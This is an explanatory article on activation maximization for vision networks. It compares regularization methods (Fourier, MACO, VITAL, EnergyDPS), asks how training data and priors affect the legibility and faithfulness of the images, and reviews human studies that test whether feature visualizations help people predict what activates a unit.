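# How images made by activation maximization depend on training data and network architecture

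## What activation maximization does and what "simple data" can mean

Activation maximization is a method for studying what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, and a computer searches for the input image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. The resulting synthetic image is called a feature visualization, a term also used for the practice of making such images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of photographs. Researchers have since applied it to large photograph classifiers, to networks that play video games and to models that predict brain activity.

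In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images on a screen while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximization as the same experiment on an artificial network. But every connection in an artificial network can be inspected, so a computer can calculate how to improve the image, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another.

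Some of the resulting images show a recognisable object or texture, and others look like noise. A common explanation is that simple training data produce clearer images. Whether this is right depends on what "clear" and "simple" mean.

### Units, layers and gradients

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. The network transforms the list in stages called layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a layer's activations are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are right on a large set of examples.

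Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of the image, which yields a map of activations, one per position, called a channel. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, channels in early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and channels in later layers respond to objects or their parts. In a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, the last layer has one output per class. A "unit" is whichever neuron, channel or class output a researcher singles out.

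The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels contains one number for each input value, which is the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. The gradient has the same shape as the image, so adding a small multiple of it to the image produces a new image that activates the unit a little more. Training uses the same kind of calculation but changes the weights while the images stay fixed.

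### The search

Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values, and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. Erhan and colleagues look for

x* = arg max a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = r

where ‖x‖, the length of x, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The limit matters because many units respond more and more strongly as pixel values grow, and without it the search would have no end point. To solve the problem approximately, the computer freezes the weights, starts from random noise and repeats the step

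xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε is a small step size.

In the 2009 experiments, each pixel of the starting image was a random number between 0 and 1. After every step, the program rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and it stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Pixel values could fall outside the range of real images. Erhan and colleagues tried to enforce that range for digits and got worse results.

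Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest. A unit several layers deep could have many peaks, so they ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

A simpler way to study a unit is to look up the real images that activate it most, called its dataset examples. But real images contain many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not show which one caused the response. An optimised image starts without meaningful structure, so any structure it gains comes from the unit's gradient or from constraints the researcher adds.

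One case has an exact solution. Take a neuron in the first layer and leave out its constant and its final function, so that a(x) = w·x, where w is the list of the neuron's weights. This product equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, with θ the angle between w and x. The lengths are fixed, so the activation is largest when the angle is zero and x points in the same direction as w:

x* = r w/‖w‖

With two pixels, weights (3, 4) and r = 10, the best image is (6, 8), which gives an activation of 50. Putting all the brightness on the pixel with the larger weight, as (0, 10), gives only 40. The best image for a linear unit is therefore its weight vector, rescaled to length r. Restoring the constant and a steadily increasing final function does not change the best image. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (Paria, Santara and colleagues, 2016) derives the same formula with r =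 1.

In the linear case, then, the data can affect the picture only through the trained weights, so noisy weights give a noisy picture. Paria and colleagues remark that ordinary training often leaves noisy features, and they add a penalty during training that pushes first-layer weights towards smoothness.

The formula stops working one layer up. Suppose a second-layer unit computes a(x) = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x), where the wᵢ are the weight vectors of the first-layer neurons, σ is their final function and the vᵢ are the unit's own weights. Its gradient is

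∂a/∂x = Σ vᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ

This is a mixture of first-layer weight vectors, and the proportions depend on the current image through σ′, the slope of σ. Each step changes the image and so changes the mixture that the next step adds. For deeper units, the search therefore has to proceed by small steps, and its result can depend on the starting image.

### Choosing the target

A search for a single neuron looks for a pattern at one position in the image. To target a whole channel, a researcher adds up the activations at all its positions, a(x) = Σ h(i, j), and the best image tends to repeat the pattern wherever it fits. Channels are also more practical to target because there are fewer of them. *Learned Features* points out that networks often contain millions of neurons, while Inception V1, a well-known photograph classifier, has a little over 5,000 channels. A researcher can also target an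 entire layer, which is how Google's DeepDream pictures were made.

Class outputs need more thought, because a classifier produces two numbers for each class. The raw score, or logit, measures the evidence for the class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three classes each have a logit of 5, each has a probability of one third. Raising the target class's logit to 8 lifts its probability to about 0.91, but so does leaving it at 5 and lowering the other two to 2. A search that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed by removing evidence for the other classes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) targets logits instead, on the grounds that a high probability does not imply a high logit.

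The logit has the opposite weakness. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the hartebeest logit will probably also strongly activate the impala output, because the two antelopes look alike. They prefer the softmax for learning what is distinctive about one class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images from logits than from probabilities. They mention the usual explanation, that a probability can be raised by suppressing other classes, but say the softmax may also be harder to optimise through. They add that probabilities can be a good target when a strong generative model guides the search. Two pictures of the same class may therefore differ because of the target alone, even when the network and its training data are the same.

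### Legible images and faithful images

An image is legible if a viewer can recognise and name something in it, and faithful if it shows what activates the unit on ordinary inputs.

Olah and colleagues describe an image that is easy to interpret but misleading about what the unit detects. The unit is number 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. A plain search produced a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then searched for several images at once, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from each other. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Real photographs supported the reading that the unit detects fur, and one that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture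 similar to dog fur. The first picture also contained fur, but the dog's head a viewer would recognize in it was not necessary to activate the unit.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the units behave on natural images.

A strong response also doesn't make an image legible. Nguyen and colleagues show a noise pattern that a network classifies as "bell pepper", though nothing in it looks like a pepper. Most later work therefore adds an image prior, a constraint that steers the search towards natural-looking images. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a study of a network that predicts brain responses, repeated searches for images that activate a face-selective region gave face-like images of varying quality, and the cleanest face did not have the highest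 activation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the two aims often conflict. Increasing the activation can produce high-frequency noise, while staying close to natural images can produce generic pictures that don't show what the unit responds to. But their formal definition of faithfulness is weaker than the one above because it requires only that the images activate the unit strongly, so the bell-pepper noise would satisfy it.

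### Four senses of a simple dataset

Four datasets come up often in this subject. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels, in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its "dataset" is the stream of screens that a network receives while it learns to play.

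People call such datasets simple or complex in at least four senses. They may mean the number of classes, the number of pixels, or how much the members of one class differ from each other. A dog classifier, for instance, has to recognise both close-ups of faces and whole animals in profile. They may also mean how diverse the data are relative to the task, that is, whether the variety forces the network to learn general detectors or a few shortcuts would be enough.

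| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Variation within a class | Diversity relative to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | Low: different handwriting of one digit | Moderate: stroke shapes vary, and the label depends on them |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | High: pose, colour and background change | Fairly high, though ten broad labels leave room for shortcuts |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Often 227 × 227 at the network's input, colour | High | High: many labels differ only in fine detail |
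| CoinRun | None (9 possible actions) | 64 × 64, colour | Low: a coin looks much the same each time | High in the layout of levels, low in the look of objects |

The first two columns of figures are facts and the last two are rough judgements, but the datasets still rank differently from column to column. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same number of classes and nearly the same resolution, and differ mainly in how varied each class is. CoinRun's screens have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's photographs, and its supply of levels is practically endless, so by those measures it is more complex. But the game uses a small stock of graphics, and a player can manage by recognizing small arrangements of pixels.

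Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, allows a cleaner comparison because it has exactly the same format as MNIST. *Effects of Dataset properties on the training of GANs* (2018) reports that one image-generating network easily produced realistic digits but failed to produce realistic clothes, a difference that resolution cannot explain.

### The claim to be tested

The claim that simple datasets give clearer pictures goes back to the 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues. They had good results with MNIST and with natural image patches of 12 × 12 pixels, but with 20 × 20 patches, searches from different starting points no longer converged on a single image. They suggested that the method might have worked because MNIST and the smaller patches were "relatively simple distributions to model". They also thought that convolutional networks would probably allow good visualizations of large images.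 The failure they reported was disagreement between searches, and an image can be clear even when other searches produce different ones.

Some evidence, however, suggests that simpler data gives poorer images. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) trained one network on a tenth of ImageNet and another on a quarter. The images from both were recognisable but worse than those from a well-trained network. A smaller training set is simpler in that its examples are less varied, though their resolution is unchanged. Both networks had also memorised their training images, which makes the result harder to interpret. A network trained to play CoinRun is a starker case, since activation maximization beyond the first layer produced only featureless clouds of colour.

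A clear merit of the ImageNet experiment is that all three networks received the same number of training updates. Comparisons between datasets are usually harder to interpret because the network tends to change along with the data. In *Towards an Analytical Definition of Sufficient Data* (2022), for example, the network for CIFAR-10 had two more convolutional layers than the one for MNIST, and the network for a set of larger photographs had fifteen convolutional layers in total. If the images from two such networks differ in clarity, the dataset is only one possible cause.

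## Keeping the optimised image from turning into noise

On a network trained on ImageNet, gradient ascent without constraints produces fine speckle, like the "bell pepper" pattern described earlier. Olah and colleagues got the same result with GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization*, even after tuning the step size. A very long search brings out some of what the unit detects, but the speckle still dominates. The network's downsampling layers partly cause this by adding checkerboard patterns to the gradient. A search that starts from a photograph fails differently, because it changes the network's label while barely changing the photograph. Nguyen and colleagues mention a school bus that a network came to label "ostrich".

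Every remedy adds an assumption about what images look like, and the assumptions have grown stronger over the years.

### Penalties and blurring

The oldest remedy subtracts a penalty R(x) from the activation, so that the search looks for

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

and each step follows two gradients:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ − ε₂ ∂R(xₜ)/∂xₜ

With R(x) = ½‖x‖², the gradient of the penalty is x, and the step becomes (1 − ε₂)xₜ + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ. Each step shrinks every pixel slightly towards zero, the average colour, so only pixels that the unit's gradient keeps pushing away from zero stay extreme. This prevents pixel values from growing without limit, but it doesn't encourage neighbouring pixels to have similar values.

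Total variation penalises disagreement between neighbours. One common form adds up squared differences:

R(x) = Σ [(xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²]

Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of six pixels, the penalty is 5 for a flickering pattern (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and 1 for a clean edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). But it is only 0.2 for a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so the penalty is lower for a smeared edge than for a sharp one.

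Blurring has the same weakness. Here the program blurs the image slightly at every step and then adds the unit's gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + ε₁ ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where r is the blur. As *Feature Visualization* explains, this amounts to a penalty that rises with spatial frequency, that is, with how quickly brightness changes across the image. Edges and fine texture contain high frequencies too, so they suffer along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces the damage. The operator r doesn't need a gradient of its own, so a researcher can put almost any clean-up operation in its place.

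### Shifting, turning and scaling the image

A noise pattern tends to work only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's filters. If the program moves the image by a few pixels before each step, the pattern loses its effect, whereas a picture of an ear still activates an ear detector. The search then maximises an average over random transformations τ:

x* = arg max E[a(τ(x))]

*Feature Visualization* gives the full procedure. At each of 2,560 steps, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. This relies only on the mild assumption that small movements shouldn't matter.

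These methods reduce noise in small regions but do little to make the whole image coherent. In examples from Nguyen and colleagues, searching for "bell pepper" scatters several pieces of pepper across one image. The network may have learned to recognise only shiny green skin. But the search method may also be the cause, because adding another patch of skin raises the activation more easily than coordinating thousands of pixels into one pepper. The image alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers have tried to get a single object by confining changes to the centre of the image or by starting from an average of real photographs, with modest success.

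### Searching over frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). In natural images the low frequencies carry most of the energy. Olah and colleagues therefore search over rescaled wave coefficients z and rebuild the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and w is larger for low frequencies.

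Each wave in the image has amplitude wz, where the search adjusts z and the weight w is fixed and smaller for finer waves. If g is the gradient with respect to the wave's amplitude, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is wg. A plain gradient step of size ε therefore changes z by εwg and the amplitude by εw²g. For the same g, a wave with a tenth of the weight changes a hundred times more slowly. Coarse shapes therefore form early, and speckle builds up only if the gradient keeps pointing toward it over many steps.

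The new coordinates change the route the search takes, but not which images have the highest activation. Olah and colleagues leave open whether this counts as a prior. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it might eventually reach the same images. However, the new coordinates seem to reduce speckle even without any other constraints, so they may steer the search to different peaks. In practice the distinction hardly matters, because the search stops after a few thousand steps.

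The method also separates the colour channels, using correlations between colours that the researchers measured on the ImageNet training set. It uses no other information about photographs. Judging by eye, the researchers found that the images looked "a lot better" and developed faster, though they warn that differences in settings make really fair comparisons hard.

### A generator network as prior

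A generator network turns a short code into an image. The 2016 paper by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose experiment with parts of ImageNet came up earlier, searches over codes instead of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues describe how it works. They took CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the 4,096 activations of one of its late layers for each photograph. They then trained a generator G to turn those activations back into the photograph, with an extra training signal that rewarded realism. To visualize a unit, the program looks for the code h whose image activates it most:

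h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

and R(h), together with a clipping rule, keeps the code in the range that real photographs produce. One change to the code alters many pixels together, so the search can draw a whole pepper.

The images have natural colours and coherent objects. They are also rather alike and resemble the nine real photographs that most activate the unit. A later version of the method learns which codes are typical and adds noise at each step, which makes the images more varied.

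That version comes with a formula that covers all the remedies so far. For a target class y and an image x, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(y|xₜ)/∂xₜ + ε₂ ∂log p(xₜ)/∂xₜ + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards the class, and the ε₂ term moves it towards images that are probable under some distribution p(x). Leaving out ε₂ treats every grid of pixels as equally likely, and nearly all such grids look like static. The penalty ½‖x‖² corresponds to a Gaussian p(x) centred on the average image, and a generator corresponds to a p(x) close to the distribution of ImageNet photographs.

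The stronger the prior p(x), the harder it is to tell what the network contributed to the image. Nguyen and colleagues report a test that supports using the generator as a prior. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with permuted colour channels, and the images they then made with the generator had the permuted colours. The generator can also produce blurry and cut-up images, and it gives recognisable results for networks trained on scenes or on videos of human activities. So this prior does not force every picture to look like an ordinary photograph. However, the colour test is easy to pass because a colour shift affects the whole image, and a generator might reproduce it while inventing the shape of an object.

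### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the Fourier method produces noisy images on recent networks, however many transformations a researcher adds. They averaged the frequency spectra of such images for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and found far more high-frequency energy than in ImageNet photographs. They did not find this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG.

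Their method, MACO, makes the excess impossible. It writes each wave as r·exp(iφ), with magnitude r and phase φ, and sets r to the average magnitude over a set of natural images such as ImageNet. The search can change only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))]

The only remaining transformations are a random crop, which covers 25% of the image on average, and a little added noise. The search takes 256 steps. Fel and colleagues assume that an image can show whatever the unit responds to while keeping the Fourier magnitudes of an average photograph, and they justify this with experiments in which people recognised objects mainly from phase.

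In tests on 500 class outputs in each of three networks, MACO's images were 19 to 40% closer than the Fourier method's to real photographs of the class, as measured in the network's own internal features. The improvement was only 2 to 8% on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their statistics in a separate classifier. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the network and the classifier, compared with 20 to 64% of the Fourier images.

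MACO images also helped people predict what activates a unit. Fel and colleagues analysed data from 174 participants, who saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to pick the one that would activate the unit more. Participants who saw MACO images had about twice the odds of answering correctly compared with those who saw no visualizations, or 2.5 times the odds when the images came without a mask that fades unimportant areas. The Fourier images did not help significantly compared with no visualizations.

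An experiment that removed MACO's components one at a time found that images that activate the unit more look less like photographs. With both transformations and no mask, the images reached an average logit of 5.05 and an FID of 208, where a higher FID means less realistic images. Removing both transformations raised the logit to 11.7 and the FID to 325.

Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of this benchmark because a prior that forces images to look natural will score well on measures of naturalness. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, which takes its magnitudes from natural images, since two of the three automatic scores measure closeness to photographs. The human study is therefore better evidence than those two scores, though it covered only 19 classes and no units inside the network. Fel and colleagues also concede that showing a spurious feature may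 require an image with unnatural frequencies, which MACO cannot produce.

### VITAL: copying the statistics of real images

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) choose reference images and look for a synthetic image that produces a similar distribution of activations in the network's layers, instead of maximising the activation. For a class output, the references are random training photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

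The comparison works channel by channel:

1. Record the channel's activations at all positions for each reference image, and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Average the sorted lists, which gives a typical lowest value, a typical second-lowest value and so on.
3. Rank the activations of the synthetic image and give each one the typical value of the same rank as its target.
4. Change the image to reduce the average squared difference between activations and targets, summed over layers, plus small penalties on total variation and pixel size.

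Suppose a channel has four positions and the averaged list is 0, 1, 2, 8. If the synthetic image has activations 5, 1, 4, 6, its targets, matched by rank, are 2, 0, 1, 8, and the average squared difference is 5.75. Reaching these targets means replacing three fairly strong responses with one very strong one, which discourages the repeated patterns that activation maximization tends to produce. But ranking discards position, so the targets don't directly constrain where the parts of the image go. Görgün and colleagues report that the method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, such as that of an ambulance.

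For units inside the network, they also weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. Without the weights, a unit that detects an animal's ear might produce a picture with grass in it, because animals in photographs often stand on grass.

The supplement to *VITAL* compares methods on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. The last column gives the share of images for which CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, picks the right class name out of 1,000.

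| Images | ResNet50 gives the intended class | FID (lower is closer to photographs) | CLIP picks the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |

DeepInversion is an older method that matches simpler statistics of the activations. It beats VITAL on FID, but CLIP recognises its images less than half as often as VITAL's.

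In a study modelled on the one for MACO, 42 people answered correctly in 100% of trials with VITAL's images for class outputs, compared with 93% for MACO and 90% for the Fourier method. For units inside the network, the figures were 95%, 89% and 87%. The study used only four class outputs and nine internal units, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room for the methods to differ.

CLIP recognises VITAL's images almost as often as it recognises photographs, but this is less impressive given how the images are made. For class outputs, the standard form of VITAL copies the feature statistics of 50 labelled photographs, and its loss does not include the class output itself. Replacing that output's weights with random numbers would therefore not change the image. The image is still useful because it shows how the network's layers represent photographs with a certain label, but it does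 not show what drives the output.

Two further results in the supplement to *VITAL* support this reading. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, the rate at which CLIP gave the intended class fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still gave it 99.9% of the time. When they used relevance weights for class outputs, the picture for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, lost the stem and kept mainly the cap. They describe a choice between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning. A viewer would probably name the mushroom more easily with a stem, although the stem seems to matter little to the classifier.

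### EnergyDPS: a distribution instead of one image

The method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in May 2026 changes what counts as an answer. They look for a whole distribution q of images that activate the unit to a chosen average level m and otherwise differ as little as possible from natural images, whose distribution is p. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

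minimise KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))], subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m

The constraint is "soft" because it applies to the average and individual images may fall below m. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and a larger β corresponds to a higher m. Suppose that 99% of natural images give an activation of 0 and 1% give 5. With β = 1, the rarer kind gets a weight of 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, against 0.99 for the rest, and so makes up 60% of q. Images that activate the unit become common, and within each group the natural proportions stay the same.

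Ordinary activation maximization with a penalty fits the same scheme, with the penalty acting as an implicit prior. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) finds the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), where the factor exp(−λR(x)) is the prior. The most probable image can be quite unlike a typical sample. For example, under a Gaussian prior on pixels the most probable image is uniform grey, but almost no sample from that prior looks uniform.

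To draw from q, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At step i their algorithm, EnergyDPS, does three things. It estimates the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy one, takes the usual denoising step to x′ᵢ₋₁, and then adds a push towards higher activation:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢ β ∂a(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ

with ζᵢ a step size. Exact sampling would need a correction at each noise level that nobody can compute, and this push is a stand-in for it. The method assumes that the diffusion model is a good substitute for the distribution of natural images, and that the stand-in is accurate enough.

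Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model. Each feature is a learned combination of neurons. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation, averaging 16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for EnergyDPS. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. Raters who didn't know which method had made the images looked at four per feature and scored from 1 to 4 how clearly they showed a common concept. The four human raters gave EnergyDPS 2.92 on average and MACO 1.92, according to the main results, although the individual scores in the appendix average 2.88 and 2.02. The raters disagreed a good deal, with one seeing almost no difference between the methods (2.90 against 2.77) and another seeing a large one (3.57 against 1.02).

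Matching the activation is a strength of this design because it rules out the possibility that one method's images look better only because they activate the feature less. The automatic quality scores are weaker evidence. Any sharp, natural-looking photograph scores well, whether or not it explains the feature, and diffusion models produce images of this kind.

### How much of the clarity comes from the prior

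Nguyen and colleagues warned in 2019 that activation maximization was not ready for comparing networks. A prior may favour one network or dataset over another, networks of different depths often need different settings, and a viewer cannot tell whether a feature in the image came from the prior or from the network.

Later work illustrates all of these problems. Olah and colleagues made the images in *Feature Visualization* on GoogLeNet, and their recipe works less well on later networks. The generator described above learned to invert the features of CaffeNet, one of the networks its inventors then visualized. The settings for *VITAL* differ by network. The last block of layers counts 100 times as much as the others in DenseNet121 and a tenth as much in one of the transformers. Image size can also affect the result. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 29.4% of MACO's images at a width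 of 224 pixels and to 2.1% at 1,024. The Fourier method's low scores in the same comparison may understate what it can do, because those runs used MACO's settings instead of the original recipe.

Zhou and colleagues added a second form of guidance to EnergyDPS, towards a text prompt describing a great white shark, while keeping the activation of the feature roughly constant, between 16.1 and 17.7. As they strengthened this guidance, the content of the images changed completely. Images that strongly activate a feature can evidently show very different things, depending on what else guides the search. They also replaced their diffusion model, which was trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces. For the same features, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but a second quality measure hardly changed (6.78 to 6.74), so the size of the effect depends on how one measures clarity.

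The effect can be far larger on a simple dataset. The supplement to *VITAL* includes a test of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, in which CLIP picked the right name out of ten for 78.3% of VITAL's images but only 11.4% of the Fourier images, about the same as guessing. Whether CIFAR-10 seems to lead to readable pictures therefore depends on the method used to make them.

A better-fitting prior alone could therefore make one dataset's images much more legible than another's, and it could favour either simple or complex data. A smoothness penalty would make simple data look clearer, because it suits handwritten digits, which are thick strokes on an empty background, but wipes out the texture of fur. A prior based on ImageNet suits photographs and would make simple data look worse by misrepresenting digits or the hard-edged graphics of a video game. The transformations also affect datasets differently.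 A shift of 16 pixels is 7% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but 57% of the width of an MNIST image.

The permuted-colour experiment limits this argument somewhat, because its images matched the training data even where the prior favoured something else. Researchers could use the same approach as a general check by changing the training data in a known way, keeping the prior fixed and seeing whether the images change to match.

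A fair comparison between two datasets would use the same architecture, image size and kind of target, scale the shifts and crops to the image, and put the same effort into tuning for both networks. It would also match activations relative to those real images produce, since the content of an optimised image can depend on how strongly it activates the target. For one feature in DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues found that moderate activations gave green surfaces with painted lines, as on a tennis court, and high ones gave a tennis ball.

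The prior is harder to hold fixed. Using one prior for both datasets favours whichever it fits better. Fitting a separate prior to each dataset removes that advantage, but then each set of pictures takes on the look of its own data, whatever the network learned. A researcher could run the comparison both ways, and also with no prior beyond small random shifts. If the same dataset gave clearer pictures in all three cases, the prior would be an unlikely explanation. None of the evaluations of MACO, VITAL or EnergyDPS does this, because they were designed to compare methods on a given network.

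## Testing whether a clear image is a true one

If an image accurately shows what activates a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. If the image is clear but misleading, some of those predictions should fail. Researchers have tested such predictions in the laboratory, online with paid participants, and more recently with programs in place of people. The share of correct predictions is called an interpretability score.

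### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task that later studies adapted. It tested units that were channels in the intermediate layers of a convolutional network. The right side of the screen shows images that activate a unit very strongly, and the left side shows images that activate it very weakly. Two photographs appear in the middle, and the participant tries to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

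Participants chose correctly in 82±4% of trials with synthetic images made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and in 92±2% with photographs from the dataset, included only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. This advantage held in most layers, for experts and lay people, and for units picked by hand or at random. When participants saw a single reference image instead of a set, accuracy fell to 65±5% for synthetic images and 73±4% for photographs.

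The synthetic images clearly carry some information about the units. It is harder to judge how much worse they are than photographs, because the two images in the middle are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing which of these two is more similar to the images on the right. Two photographs of dogs resemble each other in lighting and background as well as in whatever the unit detects, but a synthetic image lacks most of these similarities to a photograph. Part of the ten-point gap may therefore reflect how easily photographs can be matched rather than how well they help people understand the unit.

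Participants can also do well on this task without knowing exactly what a unit detects. For example, the first visualization of the fur-detecting unit in GoogLeNet looked like a dog's head. A participant who mistook the unit for a head detector would still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car. Both photographs also come from the extremes of the unit's range, so a good score doesn't show how well people could predict its response to the ordinary photographs in between.

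Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out another way to succeed without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two photographs a participant must choose between, the participant can pick the other one. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

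In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% against 80%. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer did better, scoring about 27 points above its baseline while ResNet-50 scored 23 above its own. The control experiment used photographs, so it doesn't show how much elimination contributed to the 82% for synthetic images.

Elimination could also distort comparisons between datasets. A set of handwritten digits contains few kinds of image. If a unit's weakly activating examples were all sevens, ruling out a seven would often be enough to answer correctly. A network trained on digits could then score higher than one trained on photographs even if its visualizations were no more informative.

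### Covering part of a photograph

The usual argument for synthetic images is that they separate causes from things that merely occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit of GoogLeNet and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. For each photograph, they kept two versions, with the square placed where it left the activation lowest and where it left it highest. Participants looked at nine reference images and then chose which of the two versions activates the unit more. Knowing that a unit responds to dogs, for example, doesn't help much, because both versions show the same dog and the participant needs to know which part of it matters.

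Each condition had fifty online participants, and two of the researchers completed every condition. The ranges extend two standard errors in each direction.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67±4% | 69±5% |
| Dataset examples | 67±3% | 73±3% |
| Some of each | 67±3% | 68±4% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66±3% | 70±4% |
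| None | 60±3% | 62±3% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 68±4% for the online participants who saw synthetic images. Participants did better with any kind of reference image than with none, and no kind did significantly better than the others. The improvement was small, and simple rules of thumb also beat guessing. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, as is always choosing the version whose square hides the less varied patch of pixels.

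Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with each other less than those who saw dataset examples. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 when two people always agree, was 0.14, compared with 0.33 for the dataset group. Viewers apparently interpreted the same synthetic images differently.

This test is stricter than choosing between two different photographs, and it directly addresses the supposed advantage of synthetic images. But a square cannot separate features in the same place, such as an eye's shape and colour. Some trials were also hard because the two versions activated the unit almost equally. With errors of three or four points, the experiment cannot rule out a small advantage for synthetic images.

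A result for one method may not hold for others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the MACO study described earlier closely followed this design. The study's results favoured MACO over the Fourier method.

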